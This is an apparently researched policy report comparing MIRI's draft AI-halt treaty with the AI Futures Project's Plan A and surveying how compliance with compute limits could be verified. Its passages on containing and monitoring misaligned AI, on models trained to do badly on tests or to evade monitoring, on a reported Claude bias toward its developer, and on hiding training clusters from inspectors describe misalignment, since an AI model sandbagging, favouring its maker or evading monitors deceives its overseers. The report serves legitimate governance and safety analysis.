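1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
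2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how owners use chips, while more countries make commitments on safety.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
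6. They build superintelligence safely.

The agreement has no expiry date, which makes it a prohibition in law, but its drafters hope that states will eventually have reason to lift it in the last stage.

The early stages are much easier to accept than the treaty, and several would be useful even if negotiations failed. But binding limits on training begin only at stage four. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent negotiation to reach the START treaty on nuclear weapons, while OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI develops on anything like that schedule, states would have to complete the first three stages several times faster than START was negotiated, or adopt some limits before finishing those stages. The AI Futures Project's plan for a verified slowdown addresses the same time pressure by starting with a bargain between the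 two leading countries.

### What the draft assumes

The agreement depends on several assumptions, some of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge may not last.

| Assumption | Support for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not solve alignment in time without a halt | They still cannot reliably stop models from lying to users | Experts disagree widely about how hard the problem is |
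| The United States and China will agree to stop | Both would be in danger | In mid-2025 neither was worried enough |
| Frontier AI will keep needing thousands of specialised chips | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones | New methods may need fewer chips, and China is building its own supply chain |
| States can keep track of the researchers who matter | Probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development | About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences |
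| Existing models are safe to keep using | In August 2025 they did not seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much | AI now does part of the research at leading companies |

Scher and colleagues' last assumption, that training would halt before anyone built an AI that could automate much of AI research, has held up least well. Once such a model exists, they write, states have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive monitoring. By May 2026, Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's new code. That falls short of automating research, but an agreement that began now would probably need some of the controls on use that the draft was meant to avoid. The draft's blunt alternative is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

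The first assumption determines how long the halt must last. Many people at AI companies hope that AI itself will solve alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last for decades, since leaders could end it sooner. This makes sense if restarting a halt would be harder than ending one. But states would then build costly institutions for a problem that might prove easier than MIRI expects.

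### The costs its drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps including better medicines, for as long as the halt lasted. The exceptions for specialised AI would preserve some of these benefits, but the agreement would still ban a general model that could help with many diseases.

The powers that states need to find chips and watch researchers could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to one to ten people. That comparison should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks alignment is feasible, but it has little force for someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since the surveillance would begin immediately and the danger might never arrive.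 Safeguards such as narrow legal powers would help in a democracy but do much less where courts cannot restrain the state.

Inspections could also leak secrets, because inspectors would see the training code and data of every monitored run, and some data centres do military or intelligence work. The draft forbids inspectors from taking away storage devices and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. However, lighter checks at a military site would also make it easier to hide a prohibited project there.

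Industry and financial markets would also suffer. Companies that had raised money to train ever larger models could no longer train them, and sales of the chips used for training would fall. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners if it took control of their chips, since the Constitution requires payment for private property taken for public use.

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead. It could no longer use its greater computing power to extend that lead, but it might keep more of an advantage than they suggest. American companies could continue using the strongest existing models, while the ban would stop Chinese developers from training models to match them. China would have to accept a lag of several months for as long as the halt lasted, and its negotiators might demand access to American models in return.

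## A verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

*AI 2040: Plan A* offers China more than MIRI's draft agreement does. Both countries would keep developing AI at a pace they set together, and developers would publish their research so those behind could catch up. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040, after years of work on making it safe.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, written as a year-by-year story from the present to 2040. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in an unofficial account, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else is meant to behave as they would in reality,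 which includes trying to cheat.

A happy ending under those rules is not evidence that the plan would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told Lawfare that the format is useful because many plans prove unworkable once someone works out their consequences in detail. According to Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, the drawback is that readers can't easily tell which events are recommendations and which were included for realism. thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers had this trouble.

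### Five possible policies

In the story, AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the winner chooses among five policies.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race as fast as they can | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety, but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, for example by sabotage | No |
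| A | Develops AI gradually under shared rules | Yes |
| S | Shuts down the development of new frontier AI | Yes |

A president could offer China a deal first and turn to plan B, C or D if the talks failed. In the short versions of those plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. Plan A therefore begins with an American concession on inspections.

### Gathering the chips

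The two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so governments can order both to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from each country can check the deliveries. The governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace many of the others through sales records. The search would account for an estimated 98.5% of existing chips.

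The chips would then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could see what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each government would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, without a global regulator.

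### Open research and private customers

Plan A would separate the data centres that train models from those that serve customers. In the centres that serve customers, conversations with a chatbot would stay as private as they are now, and slow connections between chips would make training very inefficient. Companies would have to publish activity logs from the training centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. They would not have to release the trained models, because anyone who downloaded one could strip out its safeguards.

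Kokotajlo expects this openness to let outside scientists study how a training method led to bad behaviour, without relying on a regulator that might lack expertise or favour certain companies. They could also look for hidden loyalties in AI models. He told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which a user had to choose between a job they were passionate about and a better-paid one. Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job, and to pick out research that supported this advice, if the job was at Anthropic than if it was at OpenAI. The effect was small, but a similar bias in favour of a politician could matter in a chatbot with 100 million users.

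Openness is also meant to prevent a monopoly. If nobody can use automated research to race ahead, and everybody can read the leaders' methods, companies in several countries should reach the frontier. Kokotajlo wants them in different countries because a government could seize all the companies on its own territory and put one person in charge of them.

This goal is in tension with keeping AI under control, since each additional frontier developer could break the rules. If ten companies each had a 1% chance per year of secretly exceeding the agreed limits, the chance that none of them did so in ten years would be only 37%, compared with 90% for a single company. The proposal relies on inspection to keep each company's chance of cheating far below 1%, and the inspection has to be better when there are more companies.

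### From a rising ceiling to a pause

From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise by the same amount at the same time. Everyone in the world can use the results. Other countries have little say in the scheme's decisions, but join in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

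| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States adopts Plan A |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year each |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million, adjusted for falling prices |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs |
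| About 2040 | Governments hand some powers to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

Development would pause once AI can match top human experts in practically every field while working faster and more cheaply. According to the proposal, people could contain an AI at that level even if it were misaligned. It would run in a guarded data centre with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying its parameters out would take decades. Models from other companies and countries would monitor it and alert people to anything suspicious. Guards would search staff for storage devices, and testers would keep trying to break the defences. Development would stop at this level because these measures could not contain a superintelligence.

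The researchers then try to make the expert-level models honest enough to trust with alignment research, and assign huge numbers of them to it. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion cooperative AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year. This work helps only if people can tell good results from bad ones. Nate Soares of MIRI expects that they could not, and would probably settle on wrong answers when working with AIs.

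Alexander suggests about ten years for this research, but the story's dates leave only about five. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue. If it were solved, AI would take final control of systems such as nuclear missiles, so that nobody could launch them in a coup, while elected or party leaders kept making policy. Giving AI this control would cross the red line on nuclear weapons that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in 2024, and many governments that might accept the rest of the plan would surely reject it.

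The economic forecasts are the easiest part of the story to doubt, and thezvi considers them too optimistic. Inspections and a pause would be just as useful if the economy grew by only 5% a year, but the two governments would have less wealth to share with the countries and workers whose support they needed.

### Why the authors do not propose a ban

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to plan S, a shutdown, but expects it to collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. During a shutdown, China might train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that nobody had found, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment. Alexander himself adds that a long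 delay leaves the world exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help to prevent.

The argument's strength depends on how fragile agreements are. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, one that starts in 2029 has a 57% chance of surviving until 2040, while a 25-year halt has a 28% chance of lasting its full term. At 10% a year, the figures fall to 31% and 7%. A shorter timetable clearly helps, but at the higher rate Plan A would probably fail too. The same reasoning weakens the promise to extend the pause if alignment proves difficult. If agreements can't last, the two countries might have to choose in 2040 between an unsafe superintelligence and a race.

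Soares thinks the best outcome of Plan A would be evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to a shutdown. He doubts the plan would work as written, but calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who opposes slowing AI down, asks what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos safe if development had paused in 2023. This is a good argument against pausing early, because researchers learn a lot from the systems they have. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, replied that the plan calls for scaling up quickly to expert-level AI and pausing only then. Tabarrok's argument is therefore stronger against an immediate moratorium than against Plan A.

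### If the agreement collapses

Plan A could make a later race more dangerous by letting countries build more data centres. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, compares the accumulated chips to "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that AI research would go about three times as fast with ten times as much compute, and ten times as fast with 100 times as much. By that estimate, if the step from automated research to superintelligence took a year with the chips of 2029, it would take about five weeks with 100 times as many.

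The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". New data centres would contain kill switches that both the United States and China could use if the deal broke down. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the United States would also build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. In a crisis each country could easily seize the other's centres, so the owners would destroy their chips first, and neither side would need to fire missiles at the other's territory. One critic, Kyle Corbitt, can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host Chinese data centres as a soft target for the United States. thezvi thinks they might agree if the payment were large enough.

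A harder problem is that the knowledge would survive the destruction of the chips. After nine years of published research, the two countries would race with 2029 chips and 2038 algorithms. Even if algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, each old chip could do the work that took about 38 in 2029. The switches would also become more dangerous as the economy came to depend on the new data centres. By 2036 most Americans in the story live on a dividend tied to compute, so a false alarm or a hacker could wipe out their income. Kokotajlo accepts that using the switches would crash the economy, and regards them as a last resort.

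### Reasons to sign and reasons to stay

China would gain more from signing than the United States would. It is behind, so an agreement that held the two countries level would improve its position, and its leaders also have reason to fear social disruption and loss of control. Some critics think this underrates Chinese pride and American ambition. One of them, Yishan, expects China to accept equality with the United States but never a deal that preserves American superiority. thezvi concedes that if this is right, there may be no terms that both governments could accept. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure was great enough.

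Open research would address much of Yishan's objection by giving Chinese developers the American methods. But it would not give them American chips, so the negotiators would also have to agree on how to divide new chips. Every concession to China on chips would make it harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

The agreement would require American leaders to give up their lead. Kokotajlo argues that the lead is worth little, because a country that races to superintelligence will more likely than not lose control of it, and even if it kept control, whoever commanded the AI could end American democracy. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are unlikely to escape their owner's control and are of little use in domestic politics. A president who agreed with him would be in an assurance game, with good reason to sign the agreement and keep to it as long as China did, but one who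 thought the danger small would see the agreement only as the loss of an advantage.

Keeping both countries in the agreement could be harder than getting them to sign it. Once Chinese companies had absorbed the published research, China would already have much of what it wanted from the deal, and the United States could not make its methods secret again. The agreement would then depend on continued growth, fear of misaligned AI and the threat to the new data centres.

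Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that the story should have included serious American regulation before the deal, partly because China is more likely to join a system that already works. He also thinks Ngo may be right that the authors reinforced a harmful idea by writing so much about a race with China. On 5 August the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic rules.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests another way to win over sceptics. Both sides would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and would become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appeared. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since several things that people used to consider warning signs have already happened and developers rushed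 ahead anyway.

### Research that auditors cannot see

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what people and AI systems do with them. AI agents that do research run on the same kind of chips that serve customers, so a company could use its private data centres to invent training methods in secret. It would need a monitored centre to test them at scale, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Even with complete records, auditors could make a mistake. In one of the scenario's alternative endings, officials approve a flawed argument that a system is safe.

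Published research could also help anyone with hidden chips. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute required about threefold each year, then in just under four years 1.5% of China's chips could do what all of them could do at the start. For that to take ten years, progress in algorithms would have to slow to about 1.5-fold a year. Plan A includes measures to slow it, and the estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade depends on how well those measures work.

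A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go much further and make it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Only people with security clearances could work on it, and Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, as would American officials in Chinese ones. The commenter fears that someone will otherwise publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware. One of the authors was open to such limits if governments had the will to impose them, but warned that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

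Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would create its own problem, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it on hidden chips without the other knowing. Open research is therefore the better choice while dangerous AI needs a large data centre, since outsiders can spot trouble and someone who steals an idea can do little with it. If a single discovery made the large data centre unnecessary, publishing it would be disastrous, and keeping it secret might only delay the disaster.

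### Who would hold the power

The writer Ramez Naam grants that Plan A has anti-authoritarian aims but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He would reconsider if he saw evidence that AI could quickly escape human control, but he thinks a sudden leap in its abilities is unlikely.

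The proposal responds that power will become far more concentrated without a deal. One to three companies could take over most of the world's jobs and choose their AI systems' values in secret. Under Plan A, courts, legislators and the public could at least see how companies had trained those systems, though this check would be weaker in China. The plan would also give Washington and Beijing a shared veto over advanced AI.

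Buterin thinks this dispute is mostly about how soon superintelligence will come. If AI remains an ordinary technology, he would side with the critics. If superintelligence is due in 2030, he finds Plan A naive but every alternative "naive squared". He doesn't know which is true. He does approve of the proposed kill switches, which would shut down everyone's new chips at once, so no one could use them only against their enemies.

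### How likely the authors think it is

The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Kokotajlo's estimates had shifted by the time he spoke to Lawfare on 3 August, six days after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, said Kokotajlo had raised the probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut that of Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. Most of the ten points taken from Plan D therefore went to outcomes other than Plan A. Frazier linked the change to the Hugging Face incident, and Kokotajlo did not correct him. But earlier in the interview Kokotajlo had called the employees' statement and the companies' support for it "really encouraging",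 because they amounted to a rejection of Plan D, so the incident and the statement probably both contributed to the change.

The timetable has since become harder to defend. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update saying that the intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027. In the story, the United States adopts Plan A in 2029. If the new forecast is right, the president who takes office that year would be too late, and governments would have to start building the monitoring equipment almost immediately.

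## How compliance could be checked

The proposed agreements differ greatly in how much inspectors would have to find. Verifying Plan A would mainly require the United States and China to know what large companies do with their chips. Enforcing MIRI's draft, which prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would also require them to find clusters small enough to fit in a shipping container. Checks on large data centres are feasible, but it is doubtful that anyone could reliably find small hidden ones.

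### What each side needs to know

A government that agreed to limits would need to know where the other side's AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's summary of its verification research. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the case for starting with the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that chips are used as their owners declare and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use could take place in a known data centre, where inspectors can look for unexplained work, or at a secret site, which they cannot inspect until someone finds it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they focus more on chips already under supervision than on finding hidden ones.

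*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and Baker and colleagues assessed methods that rely on people. Some of the methods that would reveal least about legitimate work are the furthest from use.

| Method | Available today? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Trade records are; a full register needs engineering work | Customers and the size of military computing |
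| Satellite images and electricity records | Yes, for large sites | A site's size and working pattern |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Hardware, layout and possibly models |
| Re-running parts of declared training | No, needs research | Code, training data and models |
| Sensors and network taps | Designs and laboratory tests | Data passing between chips |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Some components exist | Little if secure, a great deal if they contain a back door |
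| Resident outside evaluators | Early trials | Research methods and internal messages |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Could start quickly | Whatever staff report |

### Chip registers and supply records

A register would give each AI chip an identity at the factory and record its movements until it is destroyed. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore consider tracking chips from the factory more effective than searching for undeclared data centres.

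Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to check compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A sales record shows only who bought a chip, and Chinese developers have both rented chips abroad and used smuggled ones.

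A trusted server could confirm a chip's location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if the owner disconnects the chip, but the lack of a reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

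### Satellite images and electricity records

Analysts can recognise a large data centre from space by its cooling equipment. A 2025 image classifier described by Koopmanschap and Barten found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, about the power 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may do better, but the operators in the sample were not trying to hide their sites.

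Electricity records could reveal a building that uses a lot of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also use power this way. A state running a secret project could also generate its own power or refuse to share the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

A secret data center would more likely be underground or disguised as a factory than at the bottom of the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100 chips under water, but would struggle to maintain them. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was interrupted about every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Satellites would probably not detect the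 heat from a working underwater site, but they would have a better chance of detecting its construction, which requires pressure hulls from known shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships.

### How small a secret project could be

A chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second might achieve 40% of that in practice, because it spends time waiting for data. It would then do 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, operations a day. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips for 29 days.

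| Chips | Power | Outward signs | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 150 MW | Very large site | 7 hours | 29 days |

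A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can be completed within a year only at a site that satellites can usually detect. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs only a site that looks like a supermarket, with chips that would have cost about $31 million in 2025, and the run could finish before a suspicion led to an inspection. MIRI's draft assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which would make the smaller run about 2.5 times as fast.

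Even a very thorough search would leave enough chips undetected for this. If Plan A met its target of accounting for 98.5% of chips, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million would still be unaccounted for, enough for 300 clusters of 1,000. The owner would not have to keep 1,000 chips together. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

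One hidden run at this level would probably do little harm. A secret programme to go much further would need years of experiments, more chips and more staff, which would give investigators more chances to find it. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is therefore much better at preventing a large secret programme than at preventing every violation.

### Inspections and checks of declared runs

Inspectors can start work without any new technology. At a declared site they can compare the chips with the register, look for hidden connections and confirm that unused machines are off. But they can learn little from a visit about what a running chip is computing, and the owner can change the work after they leave. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore favour permanent access, with tamper-proof cameras and the power to shut down any chips that inspectors can't verify.

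Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would regularly save copies of the model and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval. In a run with 1,000 intervals, those checks would use only about 6% of the original compute.

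Researchers still have to solve several problems before inspectors can rely on this method. Two honest runs of the same program can give slightly different results, and a developer might design data or code to pass the check. To protect the developer's secrets, inspectors would need a computer cluster that both sides trusted. Most importantly, repeating declared work does not show what else ran on the same chips, so inspectors would also have to account for the data centre's total activity.

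Sensors outside the chips could help inspectors check whether AI chips are doing the work that was declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to check what kind of work the chip was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that record the traffic into and out of a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared work. The first is a laboratory test and the second is a schematic design, and neither shows that inspectors could catch a determined state. Software that classifies chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

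*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin School paper by Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified facility. Baker and colleagues see a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but warn that cheats could probably get around the technical checks until much more research and testing is done.

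Verifying a slowdown requires less precision than verifying a ban. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing, publish the share that goes to improving AI's capabilities, and let an outside auditor verify it. In their example, pacing cuts that share from about two-thirds to 20%. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditor.

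An audit with a 6% error could still verify a slowdown in which the agreed cut is more than 40 percentage points. But it could be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's limit, because 6% of a company's 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in five days.

### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could count its own operations and stop when it reached an authorised total. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A more secure design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. The processor checks everything going in and out, and disables the chip if someone opens the case. Under another scheme, a chip whose licence has expired would run at 1% of its normal speed.

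These mechanisms could check compliance without showing anyone the model or its data. But both countries would have to trust the hardware, and Chinese officials would have good reason to fear a back door in an American-designed chip. The power to switch chips off would also be useful as leverage in other disputes, which is one reason some proposals would have several states hold the keys jointly.

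Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Work that began now would take at least five and a half years, while the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Older chips would remain outside the scheme unless their owners replaced them. For the next few years, states would have to rely on inspectors, attached sensors and data centre workers.

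### Resident evaluators and whistleblowers

People inside a company can notice things that counting chips would miss, such as a new training method or an AI that has begun to direct research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give resident evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much research is done by AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) call such evaluators the most obvious way to verify a slowdown, but stress that the science of verification is at an early stage.

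METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how secrecy can limit this approach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. A Chinese official reading the report would have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to withhold. Evaluators appointed by both governments would be more convincing, but they would also take more secrets back to their own countries.

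Whistleblowers could report sites and projects that evaluators don't know about. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but are uncertain how effective they would be, because a secret project can choose loyal staff. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting the project, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%, but with 50 people it is only 39%. If AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will be less likely to expose them when the danger is greatest.

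Legal protection for whistleblowers is also hardest to provide where it matters most. An American engineer could report a company to regulators and sue if it retaliated, but an engineer who exposed a secret government project might face prison for espionage. A treaty could require states to allow confidential reports to inspectors, though an authoritarian government could easily break that promise. Offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families would probably do more to make them feel safe.

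### Why compute thresholds age

Even perfect checks on compute would become less useful as developers learned to do more with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later, and 1,000 chips could train it in 80 days instead of eight years.

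That estimate is uncertain, and the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI uses gives a slower decline. At that rate, the model would still take 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after two years, or almost a year on 1,000 chips. But the compute required would still fall a hundredfold in just over four years, instead of about two and a half.

Recent models have already needed less compute than many people assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with numerical limits. Two of these prohibit only training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so their bans would not have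 stopped those models, though both would require a licence for runs above 10<sup>25</sup>.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong calls this very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. It could be especially bad for Plan A, which would publish the new algorithms on the assumption that everyone with enough chips to exploit them was under supervision. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 100,000 chips for a month, so it is still difficult to hide, and the news mainly shortens the time before hiding one becomes easier.

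### Keeping an agreement effective

States could lower the threshold each year. To match a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> after two years. Sixteen chips, the number MIRI's draft lets people keep outside monitored sites, could complete a run of that size in 50 days. As the threshold fell, inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters, and the rules would affect more universities and small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other checks, since inspectors could still monitor known chips and follow new ones from the factory.

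Limits on research would slow the decline in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on compute alone does not pause AI development. If research limits reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold. But nobody knows how much such limits would achieve, and inspectors could enforce them only through interviews, evaluators and whistleblowers.

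States could also limit models' capabilities rather than developers' compute. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 test results for 179 models into one scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. In late 2025, the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and governments could define a slowdown as a smaller yearly increase. But a single number can hide dangerous strengths, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

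A simpler measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not capture what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Companies could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to cause misalignment.

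Kaplan would also track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of operations does, and they do not become outdated when algorithms improve. But evaluators can apply them only to models they can access, and only after some training. A developer with a secret cluster would not submit its model for testing, so states would still have to look for the chips.

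## When restrictions would end and how a party could leave

Limits on AI become harder to enforce as algorithms improve, and they delay whatever good more capable AI might do. Most proposals therefore treat them as temporary. Finke examines how they might end, a subject earlier work neglected in favour of the restrictions themselves. Before they sign, governments that fear AI will need some assurance that the limits won't lapse too early, and those that hope to prosper from it that they won't last forever.

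### Relaxation, withdrawal and collapse

States relax restrictions by agreement when a stated test, the relaxation condition, is met. If a treaty capped the compute used for training, states would raise the cap for everyone, probably in several steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end the treaty.

A state withdraws lawfully when it leaves under the treaty's terms, usually after giving notice, and the other states must still comply. A treaty collapses when one state breaks the rules and the others stop following them because restraint no longer protects them. A withdrawal can lead to a collapse if other states leave too, and governments sometimes disagree about whether a withdrawal was lawful. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation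 of the treaty.

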